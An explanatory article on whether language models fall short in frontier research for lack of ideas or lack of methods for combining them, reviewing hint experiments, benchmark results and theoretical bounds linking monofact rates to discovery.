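# Limits of language-model reasoning in frontier research: missing ideas and missing methods of combining them

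## The claim that AI lacks the ideas and methods for new research

Large language models learn from very large bodies of text and then produce text, such as answers, essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Researchers disagree about how far the models can go beyond what people have already written. On one view, a language model recalls and rearranges the text it learned from, so it should fail at the frontier of research, which that text does not cover. The usual reply is that human researchers also mostly rearrange what they know.

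### How language models learn and work

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its knowledge is stored in a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer feeds the model web pages, books, papers and code and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, the capital of Peru and the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes because they all help it predict tokens.

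Later training often uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the choices behind the successful ones more probable. No person has to write an example answer. A checker is anything that reliably determines whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite for a program or a proof assistant, which is software that verifies a formal proof step by step. Checkers differ in speed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking a proof with a proof assistant takes seconds, simulating a candidate material takes hours, and trying to make the material takes months.

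A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model answers a prompt one token at a time, and each token gets a limited amount of computation because the signal passes through a fixed number of layers. Hard questions need more steps than that, so developers train models to reason step by step, writing out intermediate working that serves as input for the next step. Developers also connect models to tools, so that a model can search the literature, run code and read the results before it continues. Bisht and colleagues observe that search changes what a model can reach but can't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

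### The two halves of the claim

An *ingredient* is a fact, concept, technique or partial result that a solution builds on. If a shower head is clogged with limescale, one ingredient is the fact that vinegar dissolves limescale. *Retrieval* means bringing an ingredient to bear on a problem, whether from memory, the label on the bottle or a web search. Someone who learned about acids at school but never thinks of them in the bathroom has the ingredient but fails to retrieve it. A *combination method* is a procedure for choosing ingredients and assembling them into a solution, such as finding out what the deposit consists of and then looking for something harmless that dissolves it. In research, the method might be an analogy or a proof strategy. *Recombination* is making something new by joining existing ingredients, as when somebody fills a plastic bag with vinegar and ties it around the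 shower head.

The claim about AI can then mean that frontier problems need ideas that are rare or absent in the training data, so the model has nothing to retrieve. It can instead mean that the training data contains the ideas but the model lacks the methods for choosing and combining them.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, used an analogy to illustrate the missing methods in *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*. Someone photographs small patches of a world map, puts the photographs in a bag and throws the map away. A capable human mind would reassemble the map. Arguing the sceptic's side, Wentworth suggested that a language model can chain three or four photographs together to answer a question, but would never look at the whole and hypothesise continental drift. Commenters replied that millions of people had looked at decent maps without hypothesising it either.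 One described playing a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their own working assumptions contradicted each other. These replies show that people don't assemble their knowledge automatically, but they don't settle whether models do it as well as the best researchers do on a good day, which is the comparison that matters for research.

From the outside the two failures look alike, since either way no solution appears, and it takes purpose-built tests to separate them.

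### Why the frontier leaves so little text

An old subject such as organic chemistry has textbooks full of reactions and the conditions under which each one works, but a five-year-old subject may have only a few dozen good papers, and the concept it most needs may not exist yet. Pretraining cannot supply that concept directly, and may even make a model less likely to form it. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model absorbs a field's consensus as its starting assumption and so is biased against ideas that contradict it. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the theory of crystals ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. This is a guess that nobody tested by running a model, and human crystallographers were also hostile to the finding for years. Bisht and colleagues concede that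 a model can connect two distant literatures, as Claude Shannon connected probability theory with electrical engineering, but they worry about ideas that the existing literature contradicts.

The case for missing methods rests on firmer measurements. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out that normally only the finished paper becomes public, while abandoned approaches and corrected calculations stay in private notebooks. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much even the published papers leave out. They checked the text of 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing the results. The papers fully specified 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about writing code. Astrophysics may be no better. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found that eleven of thirteen papers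 from the journal *Nature* had at least one gap that kept them from specifying a unique path from the data to the published number, though the sample is small.

Experienced researchers build up private knowledge of failed attempts and use it to judge which directions are worth a year's work. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), they pass this knowledge on through mentoring and conversation and hardly ever through journals. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature with too few failed experiments becomes AI training data that "under-teaches falsification".

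There is some evidence that unpublished failures hold useful information. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model (not a language model) on records that included unpublished failed syntheses. The conditions it selected for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those that experienced chemists chose. Bisht and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated research extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this weakness to literature that leaves out failures, which is plausible, but other parts of training could also cause it. Providing more records of failure could also have a downside. When Liu and colleagues gave AI agents the record of earlier dead ends, the agents made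 faster progress on open-ended tasks, but the record could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside it.

Some know-how is never written down. A chemist learns which supplier's reagent behaves oddly and which curve looks too clean to be true, but may be unable to explain how. The problem is milder in machine learning. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts the unwritten decisions behind a paper by whether an outsider could recover them from the code of related papers, from running the program and observing the results, or from habits common to the field. An agent with a computer and access to the code can use all three methods, but it cannot handle reagents as a chemist does.

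Reinforcement learning offers a way around the shortage of recorded methods for combining ideas, because a model that has its attempts checked can learn from its own failures. It could find a method that nobody has written down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that the shift from imitating human text to training on checked results is one possible reason discoveries by language models went from notably absent to frequent in about a year. If so, the shortage of recorded methods should matter most where checking is slow, and would hold back laboratory science more than mathematics.

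### The argument since 2025

On 13 February 2025 Cole Wyeth (2025), a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, wrote in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He published the post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Wyeth argued that the models held more facts than any person, and that a person with so many facts would surely have noticed something new, so the models had to be missing some mental function. His argument implies that they lack methods of combining facts rather than the facts themselves.

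Wyeth blamed next-token prediction, which he thought made deliberation across tokens nearly impossible. A commenter called hmys pointed out that the model's internal results at one position feed into its computation at every later position, so training does reward computation that helps many tokens later. Another commenter, williawa, added that the number of layers still limits any chain of internal steps unless the model writes its working down. Wyeth accepted both points but kept his conclusion, because he doubted that anyone knew how to train a model to choose *useful* working. His conclusion therefore depended on reinforcement learning failing to teach this. He said that a correct and reasonably novel paper in mathematics or theoretical physics, with a model as the main contributor, would "completely change my mind".

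Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, answered with a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help. It gave a plausible diagnosis and suggested a modified set-up, which worked. The suggestion seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from the internet, but he could not find it there even knowing what to look for. Demski then asked the forum for better examples. He expected some to exist because a model can piece together facts that no single document states, and he cited an experiment in which a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris. Kaj Sotala offered a report by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who credited OpenAI's o1-pro model with a new idea for cancer immunotherapy. Sotala added that he could not judge its novelty, and a reply asked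 whether the idea had worked. Both examples were weak evidence, because the chemist was anonymous and no test of the immunotherapy idea was reported.

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, which came closer to the claim that models lack the necessary ideas. Ruthenis argued that models are competent on problems whose solutions are in their training data and on close variants of those problems. He thought they seem to generalise further only because people have a poor idea of what the data contain. He expected reinforcement learning to stay confined to domains where results are easy to verify. He also said that if AI solved mathematics, which he did not expect, his other predictions might be wrong too.

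In *The Einstein AI model*, also from March 2025, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf complained instead that models seemed to him like the student he had been, who excelled at school but became a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that was not already in a book. He described their work as "manifold filling", or closing the gaps between things people already know. He wanted models that challenge their own training data, as Copernicus challenged the astronomy of his day, and proposed testing them on a recent discovery whose answer and concepts they had never seen. He was "quite convinced" that a model would soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but he did not count that as a paradigm shift. He told Fortune (2025) that June that inventing a game like Go is harder than playing it brilliantly.

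In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by METR, said that models had memorised nearly every known fact but had not, to his knowledge, made a single discovery. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) reported no example of a language model making a new *conceptual* discovery, and predicted years of argument over credit. By that autumn Wyeth had a standing list of reasons for discounting reported AI proofs: the model had only written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound, an expert had steered it throughout, the result was not really new, or nobody cared about it. Such objections became harder to sustain in March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Anthropic's Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions (note reproduced in Willison 2026).

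AI has since solved several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the strong form of the claim is false. The remaining questions are which kinds of research models still cannot do, and whether they fail because they lack ideas or because they lack methods of combining them.

### Human invention as recombination

Many scholars of innovation reject the sceptics' assumption that recombining known things is a lesser activity than inventing. Joseph Schumpeter attributed economic development to "new combinations", and Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, gives the modern examples of programmers building applications from reusable libraries and chemists looking for drugs by varying and rejoining known structures. The technology writer Jon Udell, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), did not expect language models to produce genuinely novel ideas, but he thought that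 such ideas were very rare in anyone's work and that most creative acts were new combinations of old material. If he is right, a machine that only recombines known things is still doing most of what inventors do.

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, made this into a model. New ideas come from crossing old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties. With *n* ideas, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and since that counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is

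*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

A hundred ideas can be combined into 4,950 pairs and a thousand into 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs are worthless; *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of "chicken ice cream". Suppose 1% are good. A hundred ideas then yield 49 new ones (rounding down), and the resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Before long there are far more candidates than anyone can examine. A laboratory that tested one pair a day would need almost 1,370 years to test the pairs from a thousand ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing the abundance of possible ones into usable form.

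A language model that has read most of the published literature has an enormous number of ideas to combine, and it can propose combinations faster than any person. It may lack a way to tell which combinations are good. That would be a gap in its method rather than its ideas, since a method of combining ideas must also select among the results. One reply to Demski described mathematical insight as a process of thinking up five half-baked generalisations, rejecting four, finding that the fifth fails too, and noticing a useful trick along the way. *A Bear Case* also located the weakness in selection, arguing that the human user picks out the good ideas and that models left to themselves choose them no more often than chance. A checker can do part of the sorting by rejecting false proofs and broken programs, but it can't identify which correct results are worth having. RAND considers this the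 hard part, because correct new results are fairly easy to produce and interesting ones are not.

Even given Weitzman's arithmetic, a missing idea can still block research. Removing one idea from a stock of a thousand eliminates only 999 possible pairs, or 0.2% of the total. But if a problem requires one particular pair that includes the missing idea, searching the remaining 498,501 pairs will not solve it.

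## How to tell missing ideas from missing methods

Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. It may rarely think of the right ideas, or it may often think of them but rarely combine them successfully. A toy model, invented here for illustration, shows how to tell these cases apart.

Let *r* be the probability that an attempt retrieves all the ingredients a solution needs, and *a* the probability that the attempt then assembles them correctly. The attempt succeeds with probability

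*r* × *a*.

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of finding the right ingredients (*r* = 0.02) and a 50% chance of combining them correctly once it has them (*a* = 0.5), while model B has these chances reversed. Both succeed 1% of the time. Giving both models the ingredients raises *r* to 1, so A succeeds 50% of the time and B 2%. Giving them the method instead raises *a* to 1, so A succeeds 2% of the time and B 50%.

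Running the models many times would not distinguish missing ideas from missing methods of combining them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a perfect checker picks out any correct solution. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so each model has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

That figure assumes that every attempt has a fresh 2% chance of recalling the ingredients. If A instead knows the ingredients for only 2% of the problems, then 100 attempts at each problem will solve about 2%, and further attempts will add nothing. A success rate that stops rising is therefore a sign of a permanent gap, but the gap could just as well be in the model's methods as in its knowledge.

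### Hints of two kinds

For the clogged shower head, an ingredient hint would be the fact about vinegar, and a method hint would be the advice to identify the deposit first. In a two-by-two test, a researcher runs the same problems with neither hint, with each hint alone and with both. The toy model gives these success rates:

| | No method hint | Method hint |
|---|---|---|
| **No ingredient hint** | A 1%, B 1% | A 2%, B 50% |
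| **Ingredient hint** | A 50%, B 2% | A 100%, B 100% |

A model with *r* = *a* = 0.1 would also start at 1%, but either hint would lift it to 10%. Equal gains therefore suggest that a model is weak in both. Real models will score below 100% even with both hints because of things the toy model leaves out, such as slips in a long calculation.

The test also needs a control, since any extra text might prompt a model to work more carefully. A hint written for a different problem can serve as the control because it has the same length and tone but no useful content.

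Researchers can also remove an idea or the worked examples of a method from the training data, then add one of them back. Some benchmarks supply ideas from the start. *Reconstruction* (2026) notes that ResearchBench gives models background and inspirations from the paper whose hypothesis they have to regenerate.

### Why the two kinds of hint overlap

A hint that names an idea often gives away some of the method too, because choosing which ideas to use is part of the method. For example, mentioning vinegar to someone with a clogged shower head reminds them of vinegar and also tells them what to use.

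*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supplying the relevant theorems raised models' accuracy by up to 11% on 200 problems. This result is hard to interpret because the models may not have known the theorems, or may have known them but failed to pick them. One way to find out would be to hide the right theorem in a list of fifty plausible ones. Keeping most of the gain would suggest that the models had needed the statement of the theorem, whereas losing it would suggest that they had needed help choosing the theorem.

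*Re²Math* (2026) is a benchmark for finding the theorem that a research-level proof needs. Its hints may describe the theorem's mathematical role, which gives away part of the proof's plan, but may not include its title or its authors' names, so the model still has to find the theorem.

Hints taken from real research are harder to classify as ideas or methods. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) reports an informal test in which two AI models failed to prove the paper's main theorem in one attempt. After finding a proof themselves, the authors used language models to simplify it and condensed the key steps into a prompt. The prompt's main hints were two reductions, which replace the problem with an easier one, and an instruction to study a particular set of conditional probabilities. The reductions are methods, but the instruction identifies both an object and what to do with it.

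A method can also be an ingredient. A model may have memorised a proof strategy from a textbook and recall it as it would a date, so a low *a* could be a failure of retrieval. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places retrieval and reasoning at the ends of a continuum, according to how much the model has to transform the information it uses. *r* and *a* are therefore better understood as measures of which kind of help would fix a failure, and are unlikely to correspond to two separate parts of a network.

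The amount of help matters as well as its kind. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models of different sizes varying shares of a worked solution. Accuracy rose steadily with the share shown when they revealed randomly selected words, but when they revealed the solution from the beginning, accuracy barely changed until most of it was visible. This may be because scattered words include ingredients from every stage of the solution.

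In one study, hints made up for a model's smaller size. On grade-school math problems, one family of models scored near zero without hints until training computation reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with about a thousandth as much computation scored above 7%. A hint that works therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a lasting limit, since a larger model may not need it.

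Individual problems often don't follow these averages. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models successively longer pieces of worked reasoning. For 68–75% of problems, success did not rise consistently with the length of the hint, because additional steps could distract the model. A researcher who tries only one hint per problem could easily conclude that the model lacks an ability when the hint was badly chosen.

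### What graded hints have found

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the two-by-two design with competition mathematics problems. A strong AI model turned each worked solution into a roadmap of intermediate goals. The researchers tested six other models on the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answer to every intermediate goal. They also set each goal as a separate problem. The roadmap is mostly a method hint and the answers are ingredients, so the design lacks only a condition with ingredients alone.

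A follow-up used 38 problems from a difficult American school competition that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had failed. With up to eight attempts per problem, the model solved 17 when given the right roadmap, 5 when given a roadmap for a different problem, and 5 when given general advice to break the problem down. Adding the intermediate answers to the right roadmap didn't improve the result (15 solved), so the roadmap was the help this model needed on these problems. In a pilot with ten programming problems, both kinds of help mattered: 6.5% of attempts passed with no help, 41.2% with the roadmap, and 88.8% with the roadmap and working helper functions.

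In Wang and colleagues' main set of 354 problems, the most common failure was that a model solved every intermediate goal separately but could not solve the whole problem at any level of help. This happened on 33–48% of problems, depending on the model. The result is weaker evidence for missing methods than it seems, because the set was built from problems where one model could solve the parts and not the whole, so such failures were bound to be common. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%, and some roadmaps omitted a connecting step. When the researchers gave a different small model 18 of the cases they had judged genuine, along with all the intermediate answers, it solved 16. Some failures of combination were still clear. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both parts in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem eight times after receiving both answers.

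In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) suppressed one classic algorithm at a time in three small models. They did this through *unlearning*, further training that discourages a model from revealing a chosen piece of knowledge. They then gave the models programming tasks that required the suppressed algorithm. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average success rate was 30.1% without hints, 38.8% with a general hint and 72.5% with step-by-step instructions.

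The averages hide large differences between algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never rediscovered a short procedure for finding the majority item in a list, even with a general hint, but succeeded every time when given the steps. With full instructions for Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route along every link of a network exactly once, it succeeded in only 4.7% of trials. Knowing the idea was evidently enough only in the first case. But step-by-step instructions supply both the ideas and the method of combining them, so the experiment cannot show which the model lacked.

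Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating retrieval. They left the models' weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing words related to the algorithm's name, and recovery rates fell by 19–39%. The knowledge was still in the weights, so the models seem to have relied on the name to retrieve it, although blocking words could also have disrupted their reasoning in other ways.

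Research problems provide less evidence. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 one or two source papers for each of five new problems in combinatorial optimisation. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems and failed the one that required combining results from two papers. Since it had both papers, it seems to have lacked a method of combining them, but one problem is very little evidence.

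In *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, Fish (2026) compared prompts with and without hints on an open problem from her earlier work. In the problem, a planner must choose which public facilities to offer so that every facility offered attracts at least *t* users and no facility left out is the favourite of *u* or more people. The question is how large *u* must be, relative to *t*, to guarantee that such a choice exists. Researchers can raise the lower bound by constructing cases in which no choice works, or reduce the upper bound by proving that a working choice always exists.

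Fish ran GPT-5.5 Pro ten times on each bound, five with her hints about promising directions and five without. All ten attempts improved the lower bound, and the hints made attempts about 18 minutes shorter but did not improve the results. For the upper bound, eight of the ten attempts produced trivial improvements, and the other two both had hints. The better of those two improved the bound substantially, reducing the required ratio of *u* to *t* from about 38 to about 25 for 40 facilities.

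The winning proof used a technique that did not appear in the original paper, so the hint did not directly supply the missing idea. Fish suggests that the hint encouraged the model to be more ambitious and gave it better "taste", whereas without it the model settled for any progress at all. This is plausible, but there were only ten attempts, five of them with hints. If hints made no difference and two attempts were going to succeed anyway, both would be hinted ones 22% of the time. The prompt without hints also told the model that the existing bounds were loose and progress was feasible, so general encouragement was not enough.

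*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tried a similar approach on five machine-learning research tasks. It removed the new method from a published paper's code, asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained, and in some runs described the core idea of the missing method. None of the runs given this hint beat the older methods. The paper concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than having one.

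Missing ideas may explain more of their results than that conclusion suggests. Averaged over the five tasks, hinted runs reached 53% of the published method's score. A typical run without hints reached 39%, and the best of three unhinted runs reached 76%. On a task about processing materials-science text, the hinted run reached 83% and the best unhinted run reached 49%. The study has only one hinted score per task, so it can't separate the effect of the hint from luck.

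### Other explanations for failure

A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with missing ideas or methods. A different change would help under each of these explanations.

| Explanation | Change that should raise success |
|---|---|
| No checker: correct solutions appear, but nothing identifies them | Adding a reliable checker while keeping the same attempts |
| Too few attempts | More attempts or more time, without hints |
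| Poor judgement about which results are good | Having an expert choose among the model's own ideas |
| Losing the thread on long tasks | Shorter tasks; supplying all the facts and a full plan should not be enough |
| No access to new experiments | New measurements; human experts should also fail without them |

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on open conjectures about integer sequences, with a proof assistant checking every proof. The best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 to spend on each. The lack of a checker cannot explain the remaining failures. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the models lacked published ideas. But they might have failed to find the right paper, or needed a result that nobody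 had published. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, so they may require fewer rare ideas than famous problems do.

By contrast, when Garikaparthi and colleagues doubled the time and money for the best run on each of their research tasks, results did not improve. This is weaker evidence than it seems that more attempts wouldn't help, because on Adamczewski's curve, doubling the budget would add only about three percentage points, a gain too small to detect with five tasks.

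Feedback on failures may help a model keep trying without helping it find anything new. Zhao and colleagues found that after several failures their models wrote less and gave up. When a copy of the model diagnosed each error, the model kept trying and its success rate rose, but it recovered no additional algorithms.

A researcher can test a model's judgement alone by supplying the candidate ideas and asking the model only to choose. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) does this with pairs of possible next steps for a research project, one of which the project's researchers took. In one example, a system for generating and testing research ideas had successfully run over 90% of its experiments, but its ideas had become simpler. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that running experiments was a solved problem and chose to change how the system learned. GPT-OSS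 120B reasoned that the system favoured simple ideas because it could not run complex ones, and chose to fix that, as the project's researchers had. The test measures agreement with researchers rather than good judgement, because the researchers' choice is not necessarily the better one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a deliberately dull task to isolate the errors a model makes when it loses track of what it is doing. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, and at each turn the model must look up the words it receives and add their numbers to a running total. The model has all the facts and the whole plan, so any mistakes after many turns must be errors of execution. Some failures in ResearchGym look similar. In one hinted run, the agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that it had stalled.

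Experiments don't help a model that doesn't know what to investigate. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build electrical circuits in the video game Minecraft. The agents could run as many experiments as they liked within a limit of 50 tests of the finished device. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26% of the time. This rose to 52.5% with hints that named a topic to investigate, such as the direction in which signals flow, but didn't give the answer. Adding a second agent that ran controlled experiments raised it to 64%. Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint may also remind an agent that it needs to explore, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder.

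## What theory says about discoveries absent from training data

Hints can show what a model lacks on a particular problem, but not how far any model could go beyond its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theoretical treatment of that broader question. It derives limits on how often a model will state something true that was not in its training data. Other researchers have argued that language models cannot make real discoveries at all, either because they can only fill gaps between known examples or because they cannot form new explanations.

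### Estimating what the training data missed

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings at a lake, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 20 out of 100, or 20%. This is because 20 of the 100 birds would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. Statisticians call the chance being estimated the *missing mass*, meaning the total probability of everything the sample does not contain. The estimate becomes more accurate as the sample grows, however common or rare the species are.

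Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied the estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They imagined a training set in which every statement is true and each document contains at most one. A statement that occurs exactly once is a *monofact*, like a species sighted once, and the *monofact rate* is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

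A model is *calibrated* if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. If 20% of real posts about lunch report facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model will produce new lunch posts about 20% of the time. It has no way of knowing who ate what, and possible false posts vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new posts will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for at least 99% of training sets,

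hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large training set, so a well-calibrated model hallucinates at least about as often as the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala did not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it at the cost of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that may decline to answer.

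Discoveries must also come from what the training data missed, but the bound's assumptions make this very unlikely. The reason is *regularity*, the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose the unseen statements consist of 1,000 truths and a billion falsehoods. Each then has about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so a model that produced only new statements would be right about once in a million attempts. No training method could do better, because by assumption the data contain no clue about which new statements to prefer.

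Giving up calibration does not help either, as Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation*. Under the same assumptions, a model can spread its probability over many new statements, nearly all of them false, or concentrate it on a few, which are almost certainly the wrong ones. It can avoid hallucination entirely only by repeating the training data. In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of output that judges rejected as reviews closely tracked the share that was new. But these models based each word on at most the previous six, so they had little basis for telling a good new sentence from a bad one. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation; a checker supplies such feedback.

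### A frontier of plausible statements

Scientific facts are less arbitrary than lunches. A chemist who knows of sodium chloride and potassium chloride has good reason to expect rubidium chloride, and no reason to expect a random string of elements. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They divided statements into three groups:

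- *Observed* statements occur in the training data.
- *Frontier* statements are new, but the training data make them plausible without settling them. Each has a probability between α and β of being true.
- *Arbitrary* statements are all the other new ones. Regularity still holds for these, so almost all are false.

A model cannot produce only the true frontier statements, because the data do not settle which ones they are. If the frontier statements it produces have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to frontier falsehoods is

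γ/(1 − γ).

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the exchange rate between discovery and hallucination. Since γ lies between α and β, the ratio lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, a model produces, on average, one falsehood for each discovery. A frontier of safer statements gives a better ratio but more incremental science.

The upper bound on discoveries takes three steps. On average, at most a fraction β of the frontier statements that a model produces will be true. A calibrated model gives the frontier no more probability than the missing mass, because all frontier statements are unseen. The monofact rate estimates the missing mass. Together these give

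discovery rate ≤ β × monofact rate,

plus allowances for miscalibration and sampling error. The proof also needs a technical condition, roughly that the model never gives a frontier statement the same probability as one it saw in training.

The lower bound needs one more quantity, because a model may waste its new statements on nonsense. *Leakage*, written ρ, is the share of a model's new output that consists of arbitrary statements. Only the remaining 1 − ρ reaches the frontier, and at least a fraction α of that is true on average. Hence

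discovery rate ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × monofact rate,

minus similar allowances.

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, frontier probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.5, leakage is 0.6, and the allowances are ignored. The ceiling is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the floor is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008. Out of 1,000 statements, about 200 are new. At the floor, 120 of these are arbitrary and 80 are on the frontier. Only 8 of the 80 are true, so the model makes 24 false statements for every discovery. At the ceiling, which leaves out leakage, all 200 are on the frontier and 100 are true. If 120 of the 200 are arbitrary, even a model that always picks the best frontier statements will make only 40 discoveries.

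The ceiling is 12.5 times the floor, so the result depends heavily on the model's own abilities. Doubling the monofact rate would double the floor, but so would reducing leakage from 0.6 to 0.2 with the same training data.

### Experiments with materials and DNA

To test whether monofacts lead to discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They further trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on these sets. The models' *knowledge cutoffs*, the dates when their original training data ends, are June and August 2024.

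In the materials task, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with unlabelled atoms, and must give the exact formula. One example lists iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony and gives the positions of 36 atoms, and the answer is MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a database of materials, and the test formulas first appeared in its September 2025 snapshot. A monofact here is a *chemical system*, or set of elements, that occurs only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, belong to the same system. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more that included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 5, which was given the answers.

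In the genomics task, the model must find the single edit to a 200-base stretch of DNA that produces a desired change in its regulatory activity in three types of human cell. A training sequence counts as a monofact if no other training sequence overlaps with it by more than 150 bases. The task used 20,000 examples in the first stage and 4,000 in the second, from data released in October 2024.

In both tasks, both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose. This was true after each stage of training, and whether the models had one attempt or 16. The effect was moderate. This table shows the percentage of new materials that gpt-oss-20b identified within 16 attempts after both stages:

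| | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With crystal structure** | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| **Without crystal structure** | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. Removing the crystal structure lowered the scores but left the gain almost unchanged, so clues in the structure don't explain it.

With no monofacts, the theorem's ceiling is zero apart from the allowances for error, yet the model still identified 21.3% of the new materials, probably mainly because it had already learned a great deal of chemistry in pretraining. The monofact rate of a small later training set does not measure that knowledge. The model also received a detailed prompt and up to 16 attempts, whereas the theorem covers single statements made without a prompt. The experiments therefore test whether discoveries rise with monofacts, but not whether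 the bounds are numerically right. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

Monofacts may also have helped in a way the theorem doesn't describe. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 snapshot, more monofacts led to more new formulas, both right and wrong, as the theory predicts. But on the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the model's formulas were new at every monofact rate, so their number could hardly grow. Instead, a larger share of the new formulas was correct when there were more monofacts. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to differences in chemical composition between the two snapshots, and note that the theorem need not hold when the test data differ from the training data. Their estimate of leakage barely changed with the monofact rate. The extra monofacts therefore seem to have improved the model's method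 by making it better at choosing among plausible formulas.

Variety is another possible explanation, because a training set with more monofacts usually covers more chemical systems. To test this, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples, each covering 5,000 systems, with monofact rates from 0 to 0.4. At a rate of 0, every system appears twice. At 0.4, 4,000 systems appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of systems cannot be the whole explanation. The kinds of chemistry may still have differed between training sets, since only a system with many known materials can supply six examples.

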